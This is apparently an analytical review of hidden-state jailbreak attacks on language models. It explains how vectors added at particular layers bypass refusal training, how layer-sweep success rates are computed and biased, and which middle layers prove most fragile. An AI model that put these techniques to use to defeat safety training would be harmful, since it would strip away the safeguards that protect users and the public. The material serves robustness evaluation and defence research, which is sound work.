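# How layer depth affects the success of hidden-state jailbreak attacks on language models

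## Hidden states, layers and refusal in a language model

A hidden-state jailbreak changes the numbers inside a language model while it processes a request, without changing the request's wording. Developers train chat assistants to refuse requests for help with, for example, fraud or violence. Familiar jailbreaks get around that training through text, such as a role-play, a persuasive story, or a string of nonsense characters at the end of the prompt. A hidden-state jailbreak requires a copy of the model. The attacker runs the model up to one of its layers, adds a vector to that layer's output, and lets the remaining layers finish. With a suitable vector, the model complies with a request it would otherwise have refused.

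Layer depth makes a large difference to whether a hidden-state jailbreak attack succeeds. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tried such an attack at every intermediate layer of 12 open models and found that the successes clustered around particular layers, which they call fragile. It is less clear what makes a layer fragile, or whether the fragile layers are the ones that produce refusal. Understanding the proposed answers requires some background on how a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, turns a request into a reply.

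### From a request to the next word

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the question "How do I blow up a balloon?" to show how safety training can misfire. The same question can illustrate how a model processes a request. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then wraps them in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Each token has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model.

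From then on the model keeps one vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds something to it. After layer l the vector at a given position is

h_l = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_l

where h_0 is the embedding and each u is the update from one layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. No layer erases what came before. To cancel an earlier contribution, a later layer has to add its opposite.

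Each update has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. For a given position, attention computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, passes the weighted hidden states through learned matrices, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward block then adds another vector, computed only from the hidden state at that position. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier text to later text.

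The hidden states at "blow" and "up" are the same at every layer whether the sentence goes on to mention a balloon or a house, because neither position can draw on later words. The difference between the harmless question and the violent one first arises at the noun, and it affects the reply only if attention carries it to the end of the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole input. In a chat model, that position holds one of the template's closing markers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden states over those closing markers to see how a model formulates its response.

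The next token comes from the last position's final state, h_L, where L is the number of layers:

logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

The normalisation step brings the vector to a standard scale. In many current models, including Llama 2, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the state into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Because of the normalisation, doubling the length of h_L would not change the probabilities, so the size of an added vector means little unless it is compared with the size of the state it is added to.

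### Where refusal comes from

A language model's architecture does not itself favour refusal. A base model, trained only on a very large body of text, continues whatever text it receives, including harmful instructions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of two model families and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output in 68.6% of cases in its base version and 0% in its chat version. Gemma-7B did so in 85.4% and 2.1% of cases, respectively.

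Further training, usually in two stages, separates the two versions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example replies, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's own replies are rewarded or penalised using a score that stands in for human preferences. The amount of safety data can be small. Kim and Kim fine-tuned each of four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with replies and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. It also complied with only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the balloon question was among those it refused. When Kim and Kim removed the stock apology from the training refusals but kept the explanation of what was wrong with the request, compliance with the harmless questions rose to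 71%. Compliance with AdvBench stayed at 2%, though on a second harmful set it rose from 2% to 6%. Kim and Kim conclude that the formulaic apology ties refusal to surface wording. The experiment supports this fairly directly, since the requests and the explanations stayed the same.

Refusals tend to appear in the first few words of a model's output. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of Qi and colleagues' tests, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When Qi and colleagues made the *base* Llama model begin its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. They also compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat versions along harmful answers, and found that the two differ much more over the first few tokens than later. Their explanation is that nothing in training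 pushes the model to change later tokens. Human writers do not normally write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then refuses, and a model that always opens with an apology is almost never penalized for what would have come later.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models refuse in more varied ways, including by trying to persuade the user of a different account of the matter, so a list of stock phrases no longer catches every refusal.

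A chat model is trained from a base model that would have answered harmful requests, and safety training may have done little to remove that ability. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, summarise earlier work as suggesting that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. Gu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B almost never comply with harmful requests normally, but that disturbing the hidden states brings the compliance rates of the tuned and base versions much closer together. This is what one would expect if safety training left the underlying abilities in place, but it is not proof, because a disturbance can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety training.

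### Four choices that define an attack

In a hidden-state attack, the attacker adds a vector δ to a hidden state h_l. An experiment must specify the layer, the token positions, the timing and the objective. Published studies make these choices so differently that their success rates are seldom comparable.

The injection layer determines how many layers remain to process the altered state. Gu and colleagues perturb one layer at a time, which a comparison by depth requires. Sheshadri and colleagues studied latent adversarial training, in which developers fine-tune a model to behave well while its hidden states are perturbed. They found that perturbing several layers together usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. This may well improve training, but the success of such an attack cannot be attributed to any single depth.

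Token positions matter because, as described above, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. A vector added at an early word of the prompt can influence the reply only through attention, whereas a vector added at the last position goes directly into the sum from which the model computes the next token. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the prompt's positions but not the answer's. Gu and colleagues perturb the state that produces the next token. Arditi and colleagues add a vector at every position in their experiments on making a model refuse harmless requests.

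An attacker can disturb the hidden states once, or again before each new token of the reply. Gu and colleagues disturb them before each token, and they found that the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed output probabilities grew as the reply went on. If refusal depends on the opening words, disturbing the hidden states once at the start might be enough, but an experiment that disturbs them at every token cannot test this.

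The objective is the effect δ must have on the model's output. An untargeted attack pushes the model away from its proper reply, whatever it then produces instead. A targeted attack pushes it towards a reply the attacker has specified, often just a compliant opening sentence. Targeted attacks can mislead experimenters through answer forcing, in which the perturbation makes the model output the attacker's string and reveals nothing about what the model would have produced by itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) guard against this by optimising each perturbation to work on any prompt, so that it cannot simply encode one answer.

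An attacker computes an optimised perturbation from the model's gradients to achieve a particular objective. A random perturbation has no objective, and researchers use it only to test how much disturbance the model's refusals survive. A researcher computes a fixed steering vector once, typically as the difference between average hidden states on two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds the same vector for every request. Arditi and colleagues do this with the refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space whose strength tracks and can control whether a model refuses.

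The perturbation budget, which limits the size of δ, also varies between these attacks. Gu and colleagues rescale δ so that its mean and spread match those of the hidden state it is added to, because they found that the output can degenerate without this step. Sheshadri and colleagues cap the length of δ separately at each layer. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attack the input vectors before the first layer and set no limit, because they want to find the model's worst case.

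### Who can do this, and why evaluators do

People who use a model through a company's website can send and receive text but cannot access its hidden states. Schwinn and colleagues stress that with an open-weight model, an adversary has complete access to the weights and activations and can run the model on consumer hardware. The developer and anyone who obtains leaked weights have the same access.

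An attacker with the weights has other options, some of them stronger. Che and colleagues compared 11 attacks on 65 models that they had trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, which alter the weights, did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65. Hidden-state attacks are therefore worth studying mainly because they can show how success varies with depth, rather than because they are an attacker's best tool. They can add a vector at a single layer, whereas fine-tuning typically changes weights throughout the network.

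The larger reason to test models with hidden-state attacks is that prompts make a poor safety test. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so no evaluator can search them all, and the worst behaviour found is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. They borrow the engineering principle that a safety-critical system should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) have the same aim in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They perturb hidden states as a stand-in for prompts that nobody has thought of yet, and say explicitly that they are not considering attackers with access to hidden states. They hypothesise that a model's later representations are more compressed and abstract than its input,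 which would make some failures easier to trigger by perturbing hidden states than by searching for the right words.

Casper and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection, which is that a perturbation may produce a hidden state that no text input could. In that case, a successful attack is a false alarm for any model that the public can reach only through text. The objection does not apply to open-weight models, because an attacker can set their hidden states directly.

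The evidence is mixed on how often hidden-state attacks give false alarms. In the experiments on biological knowledge, models that were more vulnerable to hidden-state attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on refusal with nine models, they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation, which they attributed to the small number of models. All their models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For jailbreaks, then, hidden-state attacks are a harsh test, but it remains unsettled how well their success predicts vulnerability to prompts.

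"Early", "middle" and "late" layers have no official boundaries, but one recent study gives some basis for the terms. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) tracked where the hidden state holds information about the next token at each layer of eight models. They found an opening phase of about a fifth of the layers, a middle phase of about three fifths, and a closing phase of about a fifth in which the updates write the predicted token in a form that the unembedding matrix can read. These phases concern prediction in general and have no special connection with refusal.

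An attack on the first layers changes the residual stream before most of the computation has happened, so it is unclear whether it differs in any important way from an attack on the embeddings. An attack on the last layers leaves almost no computation between δ and the logits. The attacker is then close to choosing the output scores directly, and it is unclear how much such an attack can reveal about refusal. The hardest question is whether models that are most sensitive to attacks on the middle layers are sensitive there because those layers compute refusal.

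## How attack success is measured layer by layer, and what the sweeps found

To compare depths, researchers run a layer sweep. They apply one kind of perturbation at a single layer, record which harmful requests the model answers, and then repeat this at the next layer. The raw result is a grid with a row for each request and a column for each layer. A cell is 1 if the judge counted the reply as compliance and 0 otherwise. Any claim about fragile layers is a summary of a grid like this, and the common ways of summarising it can give sharply different results.

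### Three summaries of the same grid

Let A_i(l) be the cell for request i at layer l, and let N be the number of requests. Gu and colleagues define three rates:

layer-wise success rate at layer l = (1/N) · Σ_i A_i(l)

peak-layer success rate = the largest layer-wise rate over all layers

any-layer success rate = (1/N) · Σ_i max_l A_i(l)

The layer-wise rate is the average of one column, and it is the only one of the three rates tied to a particular depth. The peak-layer rate is the highest column average. It measures the success of an attacker who must use the same layer for every request and already knows which layer is best. The any-layer rate counts a request as broken if at least one cell in its row is 1, so it measures the success of an attacker who tries every layer and keeps whichever reply worked.

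Suppose a sweep covers ten requests and three layers, and the attack breaks three requests at each layer. The peak-layer rate is 30%. If the attack breaks the same three requests at every layer, the any-layer rate is also 30%. If it breaks a different three at each layer, the any-layer rate is 90%. The any-layer rate depends on how much the sets of broken requests overlap across layers, which the layer-wise curve doesn't show.

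The any-layer success rate also depends on how many layers are tried. If an attack succeeds on 8% of requests at every layer of a 28-layer model, independently from layer to layer, the chance that it fails at all 28 layers for a given request is 0.92^28, or about 0.10, so the any-layer rate is about 90%. Every layer in this example is equally vulnerable, so a 90% any-layer rate is not evidence that success is concentrated at particular layers. With a uniform 5% success rate per layer, again assuming independence, the any-layer rate would be 76% for a 28-layer model and 98% for an 80-layer model, though a single attempt would be equally likely to work on either.

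For the same reason, the any-layer rate makes hidden-state attacks look stronger in comparisons with attacks that get one attempt. Gu and colleagues combined their attack with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 14% with GCG alone to 93% with both. Part of this rise comes from the added noise and part from the counting rule, since GCG alone has no layer to vary, while the combined attack can succeed at any of 32 layers.

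The peak-layer rate also has a smaller bias, because it is the maximum of many noisy estimates. Suppose the true rate were 35% at each of 28 layers. With 100 test requests, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the largest of 28 independent estimates would typically be about two standard errors too high. The experimenter would report a peak of about 45%, at a layer determined by chance. In a real sweep the bias is probably smaller, because the same requests are used at every layer and the estimates are therefore somewhat correlated. Choosing the layer on one set of requests and measuring the rate on another would remove the bias.

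### The sweep by Gu and colleagues

Six of the 12 open models in this sweep are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The others are Llama-2-13B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and four reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. The 12 models have between 28 and 80 layers each, 432 in total. Gu and colleagues attacked each layer on the first 100 requests of AdvBench, which gave 43,200 replies. They used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to judge the replies.

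Their main attack uses no information about refusal. They draw random Gaussian noise, rescale it to match the hidden state, and add it. A second version uses the model's gradients. The researchers append a compliant opening sentence to the request, compute how the loss on that sentence changes with the hidden state at the chosen layer, keep only the sign of each component, and rescale the result in the same way as the noise. For four of the models they report both versions:

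| Model | Any-layer, random | Peak-layer, random | Any-layer, gradient | Peak-layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 0.96 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The any-layer rates are close to their ceiling under either attack, so they barely distinguish the models or the methods, but the peak-layer rates differ more clearly. Using gradients raised the peak-layer rate by 29 and 41 points for the two instruction-tuned models, while for the base models it raised one rate by 18 points and lowered the other by 5. This pattern is plausible if gradients help mainly by finding directions that safety training made important. The published table gives the peak rates but not the layers where they occur, so it does not show whether the gradient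 attack and the random attack peak at the same depth.

Success also depended on the sentence used to compute the gradient. With a refusal instead of a compliant sentence, the any-layer rate fell below that of random noise in all four models, and the peak-layer rate for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 0.74 to 0.28. These results don't establish that the attack works by pushing the model towards the compliant sentence, because the paper's formula leaves unclear whether the added vector makes that sentence more or less likely. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to a hidden state, and the rescaling step makes the vectors in this experiment far too large to count as small changes.

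Gu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the any-layer and peak-layer rates across models, and conclude that the peak layer accounts for most of the successful attacks. A correlation across models cannot establish this, and the table only partly supports it. Of the requests broken at one or more layers, the peak layer breaks 70% for Llama-3.1-8B base, 57% for Qwen base, 51% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 43% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

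If the layers were independent and the peak layer broke 41% of the requests, the other 31 layers would each need a success rate of only about 8% to bring the total to 96%. But the layers are not independent, because the researchers' grids show that many of the same requests are broken at several layers. The more the layers overlap, the higher their individual rates must be to reach the same total, so the layers outside the peak must contribute substantially to it.

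A rough average also suggests that depth matters considerably, but that success is far from confined to one or two layers. From eight of the models, the researchers collected 4,862 cases in which the attack turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, and they released these as a benchmark called ASABench. The eight models have 296 layers in total, which makes 29,600 attacked replies at 100 per layer. About 16% of these were recorded successes, compared with peaks of 41% to 69%. The true rate of compliance under attack is higher, because the benchmark leaves out requests that the model had already answered before the attack, as base models often do.

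### Where the peaks fall

The researchers give exact peak positions for six models, measured on the part of ASABench that they held back for testing. Relative depth here is the reported layer number divided by the number of layers:

| Model | Peak layer | Relative depth | Rate just before the peak | Rate at the peak | Rate just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
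| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 23 of 32 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 27 of 28 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.44 | none |

Qwen base peaks at layer 27 and has no layer after it, so the researchers probably number layers from zero. If so, every depth in the table should be about 0.03 higher.

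In the instruction-tuned models, attack success peaks between a third of the way through the network and just past the middle. In each pair, it peaks later in the base model than in its instruction-tuned version. Base models have had no safety training, so the comparison helps test whether these peaks are related to refusal.

Gu and colleagues included the columns on either side of the peak so that a single high layer would not dominate the results, and these columns show that most of the peaks are plateaus. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the three rates are identical to two decimal places, so layers 17 and 23 are each one of several tied layers. In the two Llama-3.2 models, the peak differs from the neighbouring layers by a few points at most, within what chance would produce. Only Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct shows a clear step, from 0.20 to 0.36. For the other five models, the peak could easily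 move by a few layers if the experiment were repeated, so "a fragile region around the middle" describes the data better than any layer number.

These rates are also lower than those on the original 100 requests, and the two sets should not be mixed. ASABench contains only cases where the attack had already succeeded, and the experiment that supplied those cases also suggested which layers are weak. The researchers built ASABench partly for defence. They fine-tune models while adding noise at the fragile layers, and the effects of that training belong with the evidence about what the layers do.

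### How large is a "small" perturbation?

Gu and colleagues describe their perturbations as small, and their abstract speaks of "minor latent shifts". Their rescaling formula gives a precise size. If h is the hidden state and δ is the raw noise, the vector they add is

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. The fraction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the entries of δ′ have the same mean and spread as those of h.

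For any vector with d entries, the squared length is d · (μ² + σ²). Two vectors with the same number of entries, the same mean and the same spread therefore have the same length:

‖δ′‖² = d · (μ(h)² + σ(h)²) = ‖h‖²

The added vector is rescaled to the same norm as the hidden state, and so is the gradient version.

The direction of the added vector also matters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, where a hidden state has 4,096 entries, the cosine of the angle between a random vector and the hidden state is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, provided the mean of the entries is small compared with their spread. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the hidden state by 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long, so half of the new state's squared length is noise.

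By that measure the perturbation is large. It is small only in the sense that its entries have the same overall mean and spread as those of a normal hidden state. The result is still striking, because a model whose state has been half replaced by noise might be expected to produce gibberish, but it often answers the request. However, a state 45 degrees away is too distant to support the paper's conclusion that safety training leaves models without *local* robustness, which needs evidence from nearby states.

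One experiment in the paper does use smaller steps. Using Llama-3.2-3B base and 20 samples, the researchers added mixtures of the random and gradient vectors, each scaled from zero to full size. They recorded the loss on the model's original reply, which rises as that reply becomes less likely. The loss changed much more steeply along the gradient vector than along the random one, which supports the claim that some directions matter more than others. The result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because a base model has little refusal to lose and a rising loss shows only that the model is moving away from its original reply, not what it would produce instead.

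### Absolute and relative budgets

The rescaling makes the budget relative, so the perturbation at every layer is as long as the hidden state. Other experimenters use the same absolute length at every layer. The two rules differ if the length of the hidden state changes with depth, and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant. If the layers' updates pointed in unrelated directions, their squared lengths would add up, so the state would grow from layer to layer.

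In a hypothetical model, the hidden state has length 20 at layer 4 and length 100 at layer 28, and an attack adds a vector perpendicular to it. An absolute budget of 20 allows a vector as long as the state at layer 4, which turns the state by 45 degrees. At layer 28 the same vector is a fifth as long as the state and turns it by about 11 degrees. A relative budget of 100% allows a 45-degree turn at both layers. If a 45-degree turn breaks half of this model's refusals at any depth and an 11-degree turn breaks almost none, a sweep with the relative budget would show a flat success rate of 50%, while a sweep with the absolute budget would show success falling nearly to zero. An experimenter who saw only the second curve might conclude that late layers are robust.

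The same problem arises between models, and the degenerate output that led Gu and colleagues to rescale their noise seems to be an example. Raw noise made the text from their Llama models incoherent but hardly changed the text from their Qwen models. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average perplexity was 886 for normal replies, 702 with rescaled noise and 623,489 with raw noise. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 4.0, 7.8 and 6.5.

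Raw noise of this kind has a length of roughly √d, or about 60 for both models, regardless of the state it is added to. The most likely explanation is that Llama's hidden states are much shorter than Qwen's, so the same noise overwhelms Llama's states but barely disturbs Qwen's. The paper does not report these lengths. The Llama figures are also hard to interpret in absolute terms, because a model should assign its own normal replies a higher probability than 886 implies, but the contrast between the two families is still large.

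An absolute budget suits a question about a fixed amount of interference, while a relative budget is better for asking how much of the hidden state an attacker must overwrite. A curve is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it and, ideally, the norm of the hidden state at each layer. Experimenters could avoid choosing a single budget by finding the smallest perturbation that breaks refusal at each layer, but they would still have to decide whether to measure its size in absolute or relative terms.

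### The random seed

A random attack depends on which noise the computer happens to draw, and a number called the seed determines the draw. Gu and colleagues used the same seed throughout and then repeated the sweep on two models with two further seeds. The any-layer rates hardly moved, staying between 0.92 and 0.99. The peak-layer rates were less stable:

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
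|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The instruction-tuned model's peak rises by more than half between the first seed and the third, so for this model it is hard to agree with the researchers' conclusion that the variation is not substantial. The instruction-tuned model looks clearly harder to attack than the base model with the first seed (0.42 against 0.66) but easier with the third (0.65 against 0.55).

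The main sweep used the first seed, which gave this model its lowest peak, so the main comparison shows a larger benefit from gradients than the other seeds would. The gradient attack's 0.82 is 41 points above the 0.41 in that comparison, 28 points above the average of the three seeds, and 17 points above the best of them.

If every request received its own fresh noise, random differences would largely average out over 100 requests, and the success rate at any one layer would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points between seeds. The observed standard deviation is 12 points. Three seeds are too few to be sure, but the figures are consistent with many requests sharing the same or similar noise, and some draws happening to point in a more effective direction. Gu and colleagues also note that the direction of the perturbation influences how well the attack works.

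The results give the height of the peak for each seed but not the layer where it occurs. Anyone who wants to defend a particular fragile layer would need the peak's location, because if a layer is fragile for only one draw of noise, the fragility comes from the noise. Averaging the curve over many seeds would show which parts of it come from the model.

### The judge

Every cell in the grid also depends on the judge that labels replies as safe or unsafe. To choose a judge, Gu and colleagues had people label 100 replies from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared three models' labels with the human ones. QwQ-32B agreed with the human labels on 79% of the replies, DeepSeek-V3 on 69%, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 62%.

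The effect on a sweep depends on the kind of error. Let s be the share of truly compliant replies that the judge recognises and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as compliant. A true success rate p then appears as

measured rate = f + (s − f) · p

If s and f are the same at every layer, the curve keeps its shape and peaks at the same layer, but the height of the peak changes. With errors of 21% in both directions, a true difference of 60 points between two layers would look like 35. The errors are unlikely to be that uniform. The judge labeled almost none of the unattacked instruction-tuned models' replies as compliant, which would be impossible if it mistook a fifth of plain refusals for compliance. It presumably makes most of its mistakes on strange replies, and attacks with noise produce many of them.

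The judge's instructions were to count nonsensical replies as safe unless they contained something harmful. This is a particular problem when comparing layers, because perturbations at different layers may damage the text to different degrees. A layer can score low because the model's refusals withstood the noise or because the noise left the model unable to produce a usable answer. Interpreting a sweep therefore requires the share of garbled replies at each layer as well as the success rate.

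False positives distort the any-layer rate the most. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of replies at each of 28 layers, independently, a model that never complied would have an any-layer rate of 76%.

An attack's measured success rate can change greatly with the scoring criterion alone. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores several attacks first by keyword, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and then with GPT-4, which judges whether the reply is useful and whether its language is defective. Scored by keyword, an embedding attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat succeeded on 74% of one set of 50 requests. GPT-4 rated 28% of the replies useful and found defects such as repetition or inconsistency in 68%. Most of the keyword successes were therefore not useful replies.

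Xu and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human evaluators and found 86.5% agreement, much higher than the 62% that Gu and colleagues found for their version of GPT-4. The two teams asked different questions about different replies, so we can't assume that a judge will be as accurate in one experiment as in another.

### Sweeps with learned directions

Other researchers replace the random noise with a direction they expect to matter, and vary where they apply it. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 text-based methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. They then shifted the hidden states of plain harmful requests in the direction that raised the probe's predicted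 chance of success, at every token position and every step of the reply.

They tried this at an early, a middle and a late layer of five models, on 100 requests. Their most effective probe was a neural network with one hidden layer. With that probe guiding the attack, the models complied with these percentages of the requests:

| Model | No intervention | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
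| Gemma-7B-it | 21 | 27 | 53 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11 | 13 | 39 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14 | 13 | 39 | 21 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 45 | 77 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| Mean | 21.0 | 29.4 | 41.0 | 24.8 |

In three of the five models, attack success clearly peaks at the middle layer and the attack has little effect elsewhere, as Gu and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models would suggest. Ministral is the exception, with its highest success rate at the early layer. Kirch and colleagues describe it as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning, and it answered 45% of the requests without any intervention. Excluding Ministral, the mean success rates at the early and late layers fall to about 18%, close to the other four models' 15% without intervention, while the middle-layer mean is still 38%.

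A linear probe gave a different ranking, doing best on average at the early layer (32.6%), then the middle (27.8%), then the late layer (21.8%, hardly different from no intervention). Ministral causes this ranking too, since it reached 84% under the early linear attack. With only a handful of models, one that behaves unusually can change which depth looks best on average.

The controls also differed between depths. At the middle layer, the researchers kept only perturbations that left the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost unchanged. At the early and late layers, they required only coherent sentences. This looser rule should have favoured the early and late layers by allowing stronger perturbations, so it cannot explain the middle layer's advantage.

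The advantage of the middle layers might come from how the probes were trained. Kirch and colleagues trained them on hidden states averaged over all the layers. They also found that a probe trained on one layer loses accuracy smoothly on layers further away. An average over the whole network may well resemble a middle layer more than an early or late one, in which case the direction would fit best in the middle regardless of what happens in those layers. When they trained probes on the middle layers alone and applied them there, the neural-network probe raised mean compliance from 21.0% to only 22.0%, and the linear probe raised it to 33.4%. The advantage therefore depends on which layers the probe was trained on as well as where it is applied.

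The two sweeps share three instruction-tuned models, and their results differ most surprisingly on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In Gu and colleagues' test, random noise at the model's most vulnerable layer broke 45% of refusals, while in Kirch and colleagues' test, a trained direction raised the success rate only from 14% to 20%. Perturbation size probably accounts for much of the gap. Gu and colleagues added a vector as long as the hidden state, while Kirch and colleagues, at the middle layer, used only perturbations that left the model's knowledge intact. The tests also used different judges, and Kirch and colleagues' classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, rejects vague and very short replies.

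### Attacks that choose their own layers

In their concept-vector attack, Xu and colleagues train a linear classifier at each layer to separate the hidden states of harmful instructions from those of safe ones, and do not sweep over depth. For a given request, they compute the shortest shift that makes the classifier label the state as safe. This shift is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, and its length depends on the state's distance from that boundary, so the size of the perturbation varies by layer and by request.

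The researchers also use the classifier to decide which layers to attack. In the safety-trained models they examined, its accuracy on new instructions was above 95% from the tenth or eleventh layer onward and above 98% in the final layers. Their attack skips any layer where the classifier is not accurate enough and shifts the others in order, computing each shift from the state that the earlier shifts have already changed. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 judged 92% of the replies to one set of 50 harmful requests useful, and 96% of the replies to another. This was better than a version in which the researchers picked a band of layers and a single shift size by hand.

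These figures describe a combined effect over many layers, so they cannot be broken down into a rate for each layer. They also do not show that attacks on early layers fail, because the researchers left those layers out. The classifier could not yet tell harmful instructions from safe ones there, so they reasoned that perturbing those layers would be unnecessary or would push in the wrong direction. This is a sensible way to build an effective attack, but a sweep is meant to test that reasoning. When they searched for jailbreak prompts instead of perturbations, they guided the search by the hidden state at the last layer.

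A sweep with much smaller perturbations might look quite different from the ones above. *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) reports a high-gain region of the residual stream, where small perturbations in a suitable direction grow as the model generates text. A vector with the same norm as the hidden state can disrupt a layer whether its gain is high or low, so the curve of attack success across layers will tend to be broad, like the plateaus in most of Gu and colleagues' models. A small, well-chosen vector should succeed only where later computation amplifies it, which would produce a narrower peak and show more clearly which layers are sensitive.

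## Why attacks on early layers resemble attacks on the input embeddings

An embedding attack changes the vectors entering a model's first layer, while a hidden-state attack at layer 2 changes the vectors leaving the second layer. In a 32-layer network these points are close together, so the two attacks should have much the same effect. If they do, the early-layer results of a layer sweep mostly measure how vulnerable the model is to embedding attacks.

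The argument has three premises:

1. After a few layers, the hidden state is still the embedding plus a few updates.
2. The early layers transform a change in the embeddings only mildly, so almost any change at an early layer has a counterpart of similar size at the input.
3. Nearly all of the attention layers come afterwards, so both attacks can influence every later token.

### The argument in symbols

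Suppose an attacker adds a small change e to the embeddings. Attention mixes positions, so h_l here means the hidden states of all positions joined into one long vector. When a change c enters layer k, the residual stream carries c through intact, and the layer's own update shifts by about D_k c, where D_k is the derivative of that update with respect to its input. The change that leaves the layer is therefore about (I + D_k) c, where I is the identity matrix. After l layers the embedding change has become J_l e, with

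J_l = (I + D_l) · … · (I + D_2) · (I + D_1)

If J_l is invertible, a small perturbation δ at layer l and the embedding change e = J_l⁻¹ δ give the later layers almost exactly the same input, so they produce almost the same output.

The required size of e depends on how much the layers stretch or shrink a perturbation. Suppose each layer changes the length of any perturbation by at most 10%. After three layers, the combined factor is between 0.73 and 1.33, so a perturbation of length 1 at layer 3 corresponds to an input perturbation of length between 0.75 and 1.37. After 28 layers, the factor could be between 0.05 and 14, so the input perturbation could be as short as 0.07 or as long as 19. Under this toy assumption, the resemblance to an embedding attack fades gradually with depth.

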